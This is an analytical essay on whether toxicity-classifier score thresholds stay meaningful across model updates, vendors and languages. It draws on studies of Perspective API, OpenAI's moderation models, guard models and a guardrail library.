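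A threshold can also keep its meaning while the decisions change. Suppose the old version gives 100 comments a score of 0.5, and half of them are harmful. The new version gives 0.9 to 50 of them, 45 of which are harmful, and 0.1 to the other 50, 5 of which are harmful. Both versions are calibrated, but a threshold of 0.7 flags none of these comments before the update and 50 after it. A platform that set 0.7 by weighing the harm of wrong flags against the harm of missed comments should keep it. One that chose 0.7 because it produced as many flags as its reviewers could handle now has more than they can review.

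### Perspective API in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon and colleagues measured drift with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators scored sentences with Perspective API before September 2020, picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023.

The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46%. The paper's text gives the fall as 49%, in both the preprint and the published version, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but it doesn't match the counts in the paper's own table. The scores of whole sentences changed even more:

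| Score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A platform with a threshold of 0.75 would have flagged 79% fewer of these sentences in 2023. If the update had kept the sentences in the same order by score, lowering the threshold to 0.5 would have restored almost all the old decisions, since 24,947 sentences scored 0.5 or higher.

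But the order did change. About 10,000 prompts moved from above 0.5 to below it, while 232 moved the other way. Each of the 232 overtook all of the 10,000, so more than two million pairs swapped places. A new threshold of 0.5 or less would flag all 232, which the old version had passed. A higher threshold would miss all 10,000, which the old version had flagged.

Many of the biggest score changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The score for one obscene prompt rose from 0.11 to 0.89. Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because their scores had changed the most, so they don't show how good the typical change was.

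The dataset probably exaggerates the fall, because its creators chose sentences by score. Most text on the web is harmless, so a search for 25,000 sentences scoring above 0.75 will turn up many that the classifier overrated. A new version that made different mistakes would give those sentences lower scores even if it were no more lenient overall. A platform scoring everyday comments might therefore have lost fewer than 79% of its flags. But selection can't fully explain the fall, because Wu and Resnick saw Perspective's scores drop in May 2022 on news comments they hadn't chosen by score.

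A platform that used several of Perspective's attributes would have needed a separate correction for each, because their scores shifted by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues compared the old and new scores using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. The distance was 0.189 for threat, 0.153 for severe toxicity, 0.097 for toxicity and 0.046 for flirtation.

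### Comparisons that mix versions

Drift can also change which of two language models looks safer. HELM, a public benchmark, used Perspective to score text from 37 language models, but it scored each model's text only once, when the model was added. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored text in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank.

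After rescoring, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd in the ranking, where first place is the least toxic. Its share of toxic outputs fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%, but many models had similar results, so a small change moved it many places. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its share stayed at 10.1%. The top-ranked models were further ahead, and rescoring hardly affected them.

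Researchers using RealToxicityPrompts often scored a model's new continuations with the current version of Perspective but used the published 2020 scores to decide which prompts were toxic. Nearly half of the prompts labeled toxic in 2020 were no longer toxic under the current version, and milder prompts tend to get milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this practice made language models look less toxic than they did when one version scored both prompts and continuations.

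They also rescored the output of six systems from research on making language models less toxic. For UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. To see whether the systems' relative positions had changed, Pozzobon and colleagues rescaled each set of results so that the least toxic system was at 0 and the most toxic at 1. Four systems barely moved on this scale, but UDDIA rose by 0.11 and DAPT, an older method, fell by 0.15.

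UDDIA's change in position is weak evidence of uneven drift. Its developers took the other systems' results from a 2021 paper, so the published comparison may already have mixed two versions of Perspective. DAPT's shift is more informative because its results came from the same paper as those of the four systems that barely moved. The rescaling cancels out any change that only adds a constant to all scores or multiplies them all by a constant, so DAPT's shift means the update changed scores in a more complicated way. The update could still have kept the texts in the same order, because stretching one part of the scale changes some averages more than others. The 232 prompts that moved up are better evidence of reordering.

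### OpenAI's switch to a new model

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced a moderation model that accepts both images and text, to replace its text-only model, text-moderation-007. OpenAI reported a 42% improvement over the old model on a test covering 40 languages. *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, says that because the new model's scores are calibrated, thresholds set on it "should work very similarly" on later models. There was little reason to expect thresholds set on the old model to work on the new one, because OpenAI had told developers not to treat the old model's scores as probabilities.

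They often didn't. A developer replied to the post with both models' scores for a single text:

| Category | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for every category, the old model flags this text only for violence, but the new one also flags it for harassment and hate. A platform with a threshold of 0.4 for graphic violence would stop flagging it for that category.

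Another forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, compares the old and new models on the question "Which artist could help with a murder?" The violence score rose from 0.07 to 0.40, and OpenAI's built-in decision changed from unflagged to flagged. The post warns that requests still went to the old model if they didn't name one. A developer who had read about the new model could easily have set thresholds for it while still receiving the old model's scores.

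Portkey's *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI* has a larger comparison, using 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. Portkey sells software for connecting to AI models and recommends it in the post for the upgrade, but the counts of disagreements don't depend on which model Portkey thought was right.

| Dataset | Only the new model flagged | Only the old model flagged |
|---|---|---|
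| Jigsaw | 36 | 11 |
| HateXplain | 132 | 22 |
| Multilingual | 75 | 5 |

The new model flagged more texts in every dataset, so a platform might raise its thresholds until the new model flags only as many texts as the old one did. On HateXplain, the two models would still disagree on at least 44 texts. The new model would still not flag the 22 texts that only the old model flagged, so to match the old total it would have to flag at least 22 texts that the old model didn't.

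The new model reversed the ranking of two of Portkey's examples by harassment score. A sarcastic comment about a would-be Wikipedia administrator fell from 0.600 to 0.144, while a comment that called some people "moonbats" fell from 0.764 to 0.009. On the multilingual dataset, the new model caught 25% of the harmful texts, up from 10%, and F1 rose from 0.17 to 0.32. Its F1 on the two other datasets was slightly lower than the old model's, so whether the update helped a platform depended on its users' languages.

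### Can a customer keep the old version?

Hartmann and colleagues criticise OpenAI for offering its classifier as "omni-moderation-latest", a name under which the model may change. The service's reference page, *Moderations*, also lists a dated snapshot, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26". OpenAI says snapshots let developers lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, so the dated name is the better choice for a customer who relies on thresholds.

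A snapshot only postpones the problem, since OpenAI eventually retires its models. OpenAI stopped serving even "text-moderation-stable", its text-only classifier, in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *text-moderation-stable*, this was another name for text-moderation-007, which is now deprecated. Under its current policy, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to move faster. It advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching. Six months is enough time for a platform to compare the two versions on its own content.

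Developers who run an open-weight guard model on their own machines can keep the same version for as long as they like and decline updates that make it worse. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, for example, Llama Guard 4 ranked content less well than Llama Guard 3. Some guards also use a prompt that defines harm, and rewording it can change the scores as much as a model update can. Developers therefore need to keep the prompt fixed too, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that they track prompt versions no more carefully than providers tracked model versions.

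### When the classifier is a general-purpose language model

Some developers use a general-purpose language model to score content, and these models change quickly. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its name. Research on how such updates affect scores has mostly looked at other kinds of grading, but the task is similar because the model also reads a text and gives it a number according to written instructions.

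In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. They then checked how many of the top 30% under the old version fell out of the top 30% under the new one.

| Update | Change in average score | Top 30% replaced | Pairs with tied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations more lenient | 37% | 18% |
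| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover is noise, because the models don't always give a proposal the same score twice. Zhang and Yang still conclude that a single correction can't undo these updates. An order-preserving adjustment fixed the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals had moved.

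The Mistral update caused a different kind of failure, in which the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate them. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, and someone who read only those would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the request for a score restored some of the spread. On a set of code reviews, the new version could tell good work from bad as well as the old one, so a test on one kind of content might not have revealed the failure on another.

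Knowing that a model is newer doesn't help a developer guess which way to move the threshold. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that graded essays. All five changed how strictly the model graded, but some made it stricter and others more lenient, even between successive updates to models from the same provider.

Stating the standard in the prompt may not help either. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus reviewed 24 research papers after being told that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 92% of the papers, and Opus 5.5 to only 12%. Nineteen papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way, as would happen if the newer version were simply stricter. A lower cut-off for Opus 5.5 might therefore remove much of the difference, although 24 papers are too few to rule out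 that the two versions also rank papers differently.

### The case for silent updates

Jigsaw often updated Perspective without announcing it. It ran a mailing list for changes but told subscribers that it couldn't notify them of every update. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the fall in UDDIA's results.

Providers have good reasons to retrain classifiers. People invent new slurs and coded insults, so a classifier that never changes will miss more and more of them. Retraining can also remove biases. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic, and many of the prompts whose scores Pozzobon and colleagues saw drop below 0.5 contained the words "black" or "white". OpenAI reduced a similar bias in an earlier model by adding 69,000 synthetic examples, in which the same insulting sentence described either a group of people or an object such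 as a blanket. Average AUPRC on hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

Automatic updates are especially useful to small sites, which may have nobody to test a new version. If Jigsaw had kept old versions available, some of those sites might still be deleting posts by gay men. This is a serious argument for making the newest version the default and eventually retiring old ones.

A provider can retrain a classifier openly by announcing the change, publishing the new version under a new name and keeping the old one running for a few months. A small site needs that announcement because an update that removes a bias may also lower most other scores. If the site leaves its threshold at 0.75, it will then miss abuse that it used to catch. Its moderators would see fewer flags and might wrongly conclude that their users had become less abusive.

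A new version of a classifier can cause even more trouble for researchers. The average score of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts fell by about a third between 2020 and 2023, although the text was the same. A researcher who scored a forum's new comments each year could have found a similar decline and published it as a change in how people talk. Rescoring all the comments with one version would prevent this mistake, but only if the researcher had kept the text. If a study names a fixed version, even a biased one, others can repeat the measurement and work out how much the bias matters.

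### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026, citing advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool. This is a drastic version change for anyone with a threshold, because after that date nobody will be able to score a comment with both Perspective and its replacement.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Apart from 18 critiques, they sorted the papers by how the researchers had used it:

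| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a classifier to test or compare with others | 83 |
| To judge language models' output | 61 |
| To measure toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| To filter training data for language models | 29 |

The last group shows that some effects of Perspective's scores will remain after Perspective is gone. When a developer removes all text scoring above a threshold from the training data, the resulting language model is not trained on that text, however later versions of Perspective would have scored it.

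Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets to preserve a record of them. Developers of a new classifier can score the same texts and compare their scores with Perspective's. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Hartmann and colleagues also ask Jigsaw to publish its model versions for each language, its instructions to raters and its remaining data on how scores were distributed.

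The archive records Perspective as it was near the end of its service, so it can't show what a score of 0.7 meant in a 2019 study unless the researchers published their scores at the time. It also contains none of the private comments that platforms moderate. To find out which threshold on another service corresponds to its own 0.7 on Perspective, a platform needs to save Perspective's scores for a sample of its comments before the end of December.

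## Can a threshold be carried from one vendor to another?

Most alternatives to Perspective also return numbers from 0 to 1, so a platform that has to replace it might keep its old threshold. *Lost in Moderation* provides the best evidence of what could happen. For this 2024 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries, drawn from four datasets, to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw.

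### The same texts, five services

One dataset, ToxiGen, contains partly machine-written statements that express hate through stereotypes and insinuation, usually without slurs. Half of the 7,800 texts in the test were hateful.

| Service | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 51.9% | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Google's text moderation | 39.1% | 35.5% | 62.7% | 65.0% |
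| Microsoft's Content Moderator | 16.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% | 67.0% |
| OpenAI | unclear | unclear | 70.3% | 87.2% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 82.9% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless texts and Google wrongly flagged 39.1%, but Perspective missed more than twice as many hateful texts. On HateXplain, a set of short and openly hateful or offensive posts, the false positive rates were 42.3% for Perspective and 76.8% for Google, so no fixed conversion would turn one service's error rates into the other's.

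OpenAI's published error rates on ToxiGen, 5.6% and 33.2%, would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the reported accuracy is 70.3%. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer's *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the audit, gives error rates of 33.2% and 56.0%, which don't match that accuracy either. Rates of 3.32% and 56.0% would match it, so a decimal point may have been misplaced.

The paper doesn't list a threshold for each service. The only one it gives is 0.5, in an experiment that examined the same errors, so the researchers probably used 0.5 throughout. But the earlier version mentions that the services also return yes/no flags, so some of the results could come from those. Of the five providers, only Jigsaw gave customers guidance on choosing a threshold, and Google told users not to depend on its scores "for reliability or accuracy".

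### A badly placed threshold or a poor ranking?

Perspective and Google had almost the same accuracy on ToxiGen, but for different reasons. Comparing accuracy with AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, helps show whether errors come from a badly placed threshold or from a classifier that can't tell toxic texts from benign ones.

At any threshold, subtract the share of harmless texts flagged from the share of hateful texts flagged, and let J be the largest difference. When half the texts are hateful, the best possible accuracy is (1 + J) / 2. J also limits the AUC. If a share x of harmless texts score above a particular harmless text, then at most x + J of the hateful ones do, and never more than all of them. Averaging over the harmless texts gives

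AUC ≤ 1/2 + J − J²/2

Perspective's AUC of 82.9% means that J must be at least 0.415. Some threshold would therefore have classified at least 71% of ToxiGen correctly, nine points more than the audit's threshold did. Perspective's main problem on this dataset was that its threshold was too high.

If a higher score always means a higher chance of hate, a classifier's accuracy on a set where half the items are hateful can't exceed its AUC at any threshold. Google's accuracy was 62.7% and its AUC was 65.0%, so changing the threshold could have raised accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

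The diagnosis applies only to the content tested. Lowering Perspective's threshold to suit ToxiGen would have made it flag even more of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where it already flagged 42.3%. AUC is also not always a ceiling on accuracy. On SBIC, a dataset about social stereotypes, Amazon's accuracy of 80.1% was higher than its AUC of 72.7%. Either some texts that Amazon scored higher were less likely to be hateful than texts it scored lower, or the researchers calculated the two figures from different outputs.

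Some rankings were worse than random. For HateXplain posts about Jewish people, Google scored 31% on a version of AUC that mixes each group's posts with others. A hateful post in that mixture usually scored below a harmless one, so changing the threshold couldn't have corrected the ranking.

### Audits of newer classifiers

OpenAI has since retired its text-only classifier, Microsoft has replaced Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety, and Perspective is about to close. The audit's error rates are therefore a poor guide to the products customers can buy in late 2026, but newer studies also find large differences between classifiers.

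*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems included Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for exclusion or violence. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent Detecting Hate Speech*, Mistral's service was the most likely to call a sentence hateful, while GPT-4o and Perspective were the most measured.

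Raising the threshold for Mistral's service may not bring it into line with Perspective, because Mistral's service isn't simply stricter. The systems agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about class, education or people's interests. A threshold that matched two systems on sentences about race could therefore still leave them far apart on sentences about class. The study doesn't show which system is right.

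*GuardSet-X* (2025) found that the performance of guard models also varied widely between categories of risk, and that the models often erred towards missing harmful content rather than flagging harmless content. A customer who changes guard models may therefore need a new threshold for each category.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested current content classifiers on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. Annotators from those groups judged about 59% of the posts to be reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Perspective were no more accurate than that. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers built it to judge requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Chance and Chang conclude that whether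 a reclaimed post stays up depends more on the platform's choice of vendor than on its stated policy.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards, avoids comparing unlike scores by reducing every system's output on 7,232 prompts to "safe" or "unsafe". Comparing these verdicts is a fair way to compare products as they come, but each verdict depends on a threshold or policy that someone chose, so a customer couldn't use the results to work out which score on one guard corresponds to 0.7 on another.

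### Categories and policies

Categories with similar names can cover different content, and some services have no equivalent category. Content Moderator had one category for offensive text, one for profanity and two for sexual content, but none for hate. Google had 16 categories, including religion, health, finance and politics, which are topics rather than harms. To compare the services, Hartmann and colleagues picked the categories that best fitted each dataset and used the highest score among them.

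Google's topic categories might explain some of its strange results, if their scores were included in the comparison. On ToxiGen, Google flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, though only half were hateful. Its ranking was also especially poor for texts about Muslims and disabled people, who are likely to come up in discussions of religion and health. Words that pushed harmless texts over the threshold included "tax", "weapon" and "mormon". But the researchers tried different sets of categories and still found that Google flagged too much, although they couldn't rule out a mistake of their own.

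Taking the highest score also favours services with fewer categories when the aim is to avoid false positives. Suppose each category wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others. A service with four categories would flag about 4% of harmless texts, and one with thirteen would flag about 12%. Real categories overlap, so the difference would be smaller, but a customer who moves to a service with more categories may need higher thresholds to keep the same number of false positives.

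Matching categories can have different policies behind them. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy names racial slurs, while Llama Guard 3's covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur falls under the first policy but not the second, so both models could follow their policies perfectly and still give the same post opposite scores. In practice, Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed slurs anyway, so its policy is an imperfect guide to its behaviour.

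A customer who rewrites ShieldGemma's policy can get much the same effect as moving the threshold. When Chance and Chang added that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. With the threshold still at 0.5, F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang say ShieldGemma didn't get better at telling the two uses apart. The sigmoid could explain why scores for reclaimed posts fell further even so, because subtracting 1 from the raw value lowers a score of 0.50 by 0.23 and a score of 0.95 by only 0.08.

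The labels in an audit reflect a policy too, and some apparent errors are disagreements with that policy. Hartmann and colleagues reread a sample of the services' mistakes on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged 13% of Perspective's false positives to be hateful and 11% of its misses not to be. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label most of its test data. In a sample of 900 texts that people also labelled, the model labelled 58 harmless texts hateful and 19 hateful texts harmless, an imbalance that makes a strict detector look better than it is.

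### One field for two kinds of number

Some vendors' scores also measure likelihood, while others measure severity. Software can hide this difference. For example, Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives many classifiers and guard models a common interface. Whichever one a developer chooses, the result includes a "score" field, where higher means riskier.

*Azure Content Safety*, in the library's current documentation, describes that field for Microsoft's service as the highest severity in any of four categories, divided by 7. *OpenAI Moderation* describes it for OpenAI's service as the highest probability in any of 13 categories. Dividing by 7 gives the two scores the same range but doesn't turn a severity into a probability.

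Here is how two invented messages might score:

| Message | OpenAI score | Azure severity | Azure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unmistakable but petty insult | 0.95 | 2 | 0.29 |
| A veiled threat to kill | 0.40 | 6 | 0.86 |

An application that blocks any score of 0.5 or more would block only the insult with OpenAI and only the threat with Azure, though both services could be working as intended. The scores also have different steps. With Azure, a threshold of 0.5 blocks severities of 4 and above, and a threshold of 0.9 blocks only severity 7. When Azure reports just its four main levels (0, 2, 4 and 6), the highest possible score is 0.86, so a threshold of 0.9 would block nothing.

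The library's "threshold" setting also works differently for each service. Azure's takes a whole number from 0 to 7 and defaults to 2, which is about 0.29 on the shared range. OpenAI's defaults to 0.5. Raising either threshold makes the filter more lenient, but only up to a point for OpenAI, because the library still rejects anything that OpenAI itself flags. A developer who copied Azure's 2 into OpenAI's setting would switch off the score test, since no probability exceeds 2.

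The library can also average Azure's four severities instead of taking the highest. A message with the maximum of 7 for violence and 0 for everything else would then average 1.75, which is below the default threshold of 2. The message would count as acceptable overall, even though the violence category would still show as triggered.

Drupal, a system for building websites, has a similar problem. Developers can combine several checks and set a "stop threshold" for their total. In *Guardrail set*, a user named mike pointed out that the three included checks could each contribute only 0 or 1, so any threshold between 0 and 1 had the same effect.

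### The case for a common interface

A common interface is still useful. In *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai explains that most guards prepare text and report results differently, which makes it hard to find one that suits a particular application. The any-guardrail library lets a developer try several on the same content by changing little more than the guard's name. That makes it easier to leave a service that is closing, and it lets small teams test alternatives they might otherwise never try.

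any-guardrail also keeps the original information. A developer can look up Azure's severity for each category or OpenAI's full response. The main result is a yes/no verdict, which the library works out with settings specific to each service, so an application that uses only the verdict never compares a severity with a probability. These are good reasons to keep the interface. They don't support the claim in *Types*, another page of the documentation, that applications can swap guardrails "without changes". The code may run unchanged, but the standard for blocking content can change without anyone noticing. Mozilla.ai itself acknowledges that a guard's categories may not match what a company needs.

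Vendors could partly solve this problem by agreeing on what a particular score means. Fiddler, according to its documentation, rescales its scores so that 0.5 is the default threshold for all 11 of its categories. If every vendor did this, 0.5 would at least mark the point at which each vendor flags content by default. Their policies and error rates could still differ, and a score of 0.8 could still mean something different for each vendor.

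For a threshold to be portable, each score would need to come with more information:

- whether it is a probability, a severity or only a ranking, and which values it can take
- the definition of the category and the policy that labellers followed
- the version of the model and any prompt it used
- the error rates at several thresholds, on a named dataset with a known base rate
- whether the service scored the category at all, so that a missing score can't pass for a 0.

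The library already applies a similar rule to test results. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, it treats two results as comparable only if they use the same dataset version, treatment of labels, metric, way of choosing a threshold and testing software. It also records missing results as missing, not as 0. Live scores have no such safeguards, and the pages for Azure and OpenAI don't yet list any test results. But the library could add the type of score and the evidence for a threshold to the machine-readable details that, according to *Taxonomy*, it publishes for every guardrail.

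An application could use this information to avoid applying a probability threshold to a severity score. It still couldn't calculate the right threshold for a new vendor, because two services with the same definitions can rank the same content differently.

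## Does one threshold work across languages?

A platform that stays with one vendor still has to check its threshold if its users write in several languages. Using scores collected in 2022 and 2023, Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective rated German texts as more toxic than their English translations. A platform with a single threshold could therefore remove a post written in German but keep the same post in English.

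### German tweets in English

Nogara and colleagues scored 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 in Austria, Germany and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. People in different countries may write different things, so the researchers then compared German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with their English machine translations. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English.

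Both medians are far below any threshold a platform would use, so the researchers simulated removing tweets from a random sample of 10,000. At 0.7, the threshold Jigsaw recommended, a platform would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in translation, though this ratio is uncertain because few of the translations can have scored that high. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median increase was 430%, or more than five times as many tweets.

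A shift in the German scale alone would be simple to correct. Going from 0.132 to 0.012 means subtracting about 2.5 from the raw value, so a German tweet would need a score of 0.97 to match an English score of 0.7. But more than 10% of the German results also shared a handful of scores, identical to eight decimal places, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Correcting the shift would not fix this, because no threshold can separate tweets with the same score.

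The researchers couldn't find the cause of the spikes. Umlauts don't explain them, because Swedish tweets had no such spikes and German tweets had them with or without special letters. Two simple classifiers also couldn't predict from a tweet's words whether it would get one of the recurring scores.

Nogara and colleagues conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets, because a tweet's German score correlated at 0.9 with the gap between its German and English scores. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the English scores were close to 0. The gap therefore nearly equals the German score, and the two would correlate strongly whether or not the bias is worse for more toxic tweets.

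### Could the translation be responsible?

Machine translation might soften a tweet by leaving out slang or swear words, in which case the English version's lower score would be correct. Nogara and colleagues tested this by putting Italian tweets through the same translation software. The median difference in score was about 0.01 or less, compared with 0.085 for German, so translation into English doesn't lower scores for every language. But the median Italian tweet scored only 0.026, which left almost no room for a drop, and the software may handle Italian slang better than German slang.

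For a better test, the researchers translated 10,000 tweets from a third language, Italian, into both German and English, so that any softening in translation should affect both versions. They report results similar to the earlier ones but give no figures.

They also avoided translation by scoring the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia pages that exist in both German and English. The German summaries scored significantly higher and had the same kind of spikes, which were absent from summaries in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. German and English editors write their pages independently, so the summaries aren't identical, but encyclopedias contain few swear words that a writer could soften.

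Together, these checks are strong evidence that Perspective overrated ordinary German text. The tenfold difference at 0.7 is less certain because it depends on translations of the most toxic tweets, which can lose the most toxicity when translated.

The bias could also have misled researchers who compared countries. Nogara and colleagues point to a study by Hoseini and colleagues, which used Perspective and found German messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. Some or all of that difference may have come from the classifier.

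### Measurement invariance

Test makers face the same problem when they translate an exam or a questionnaire. An instrument has *measurement invariance* if a score means the same thing for different groups or languages. Researchers usually test this in stages, each of which assumes the one before:

1. *Same structure.* The instrument measures the same thing in every language. A classifier fails here if its score reflects hostility in English but mostly reflects mentions of religion in Urdu.
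2. *Same sensitivity.* A given increase in severity raises the score by the same amount in every language.
3. *Same zero point.* Texts of equal severity get the same score on average.

Researchers can test whether a questionnaire has the same structure in each language by checking whether answers to the same questions correlate. A single harm score doesn't allow this check, so a platform would have to compare the score with several human judgements in each language, such as how hostile, threatening and obscene each text is.

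For a classifier that passes the first stage, a simple model of the raw value z is

z = b + a × s + d

Here s is the text's severity, a is the sensitivity in that language, b is the zero point, and d is a deviation specific to one text in one language. A text with a large d shows *differential item functioning*, meaning it scores differently from an equally severe text in another language, even after allowing for the overall difference between the languages.

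Suppose a platform wants to flag the slur and the threat in this table but not the joke or the insult. A threshold of 0.7 does this in English. Each of the other columns shows a language in which the classifier's scores have one fault.

| Text | English | Lower zero point | Half the sensitivity | One misread idiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless joke | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Petty insult | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
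| Slur | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Veiled threat | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

At 0.7, the platform misses the slur in the second and third languages. Lowering the threshold to 0.46 in one and 0.60 in the other gives the same decisions as in English, because the classifier still ranks the texts in the right order. In the last language, the classifier doesn't recognise the idiom that expresses the threat. Any threshold low enough to catch the threat also flags the insult, so the platform needs a better classifier or human reviewers who know the idiom.

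A separate threshold for each language corrects only one point on the scale. A platform that also bans users at 0.9 in English would need to find the equivalent of 0.9 in every other language, and where the sensitivity differs, the two thresholds have to move by different amounts. Separate thresholds also don't help researchers who average scores, because they would have to convert every score before comparing languages.

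### Separating the language from the text

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, estimated the two kinds of difference separately. They studied whether chatbots refused harmful requests rather than how classifiers scored them, but the statistics would be much the same. They sent 315 requests in ten languages to 61 chatbot configurations, ten times each.

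The model is a more flexible version of the Rasch model. It splits the difficulty of refusing a request into three parts: how hard the request is to refuse in English, a shift shared by all requests in a given language, and a shift specific to that request in that language. If a classifier's errors divide in the same way, setting a separate threshold for each language can correct for the shared shift but not the request-specific one.

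The data alone can't determine this split, because adding 1 to the amount for Thai and subtracting 1 from each request's individual deviation in Thai would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in every language and used them to fix the scale. They also assumed that most individual deviations are close to zero. If those 40 requests had all become harder in Thai for the same reason, the model would wrongly attribute the change to the language as a whole.

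The largest individual deviations were mostly in physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the extreme cases. The direction of the language effect was also hard to predict. English was the worst language for 22 of the 61 configurations, even though safeguards are supposed to be weakest in languages with little training data. Lowering the threshold for every language other than English could therefore make matters worse in some of them.

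### Do people in different countries judge harm alike?

A difference in scores between languages may be accurate. Perspective's scores are supposed to reflect readers' reactions, so if German readers take offence more easily, the German version should score higher. Nogara and colleagues didn't ask German or English speakers to rate the tweets, so they can't rule this out. But readers' attitudes wouldn't repeatedly produce the same score to eight decimal places, and German speakers probably don't find encyclopedia entries more offensive than English speakers do.

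People in different countries disagree about which harms are worst. Jiang and colleagues surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. They asked how much the person who posted the content should be fined and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately, because a five-point scale would have limited the answers. They averaged the answers and ranked the types for each country.

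Correlations between pairs of countries' rankings ranged from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines). The highest and lowest rankings were 45 places apart for both sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury. Egyptians ranked sexually explicit language as relatively severe. Brazilians and Americans were relatively lenient about marijuana sales, which Vietnamese and Indonesians took more seriously.

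Countries agreed more about the most and least severe types. This is partly an effect of ranking, because a type whose average rank is near the top can't vary much between countries. Each type got only about 100 ratings per country, so some of the disagreement about the types in the middle must also be due to chance.

Severity also rose more steeply in some countries than in others. On the curves Jiang and colleagues fitted, the worst type of content was about 7.5 times as severe as the mildest in Vietnam, but only 2.7 times as severe in India. This gap looks like a difference in sensitivity, but it could also mean that Indian participants disagreed more with each other, which would pull their averages closer together.

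To check whether a classifier is biased or speakers of different languages really judge comments differently, a platform could ask native speakers to rate a sample in each language. Suppose 70% of English speakers object to English comments scoring 0.7, but only 40% of German speakers object to German comments with that score. The classifier is then scoring German comments too high. If 70% object to comments with that score in both languages, a translated comment can still score higher in German, but only because German readers object to it more often.

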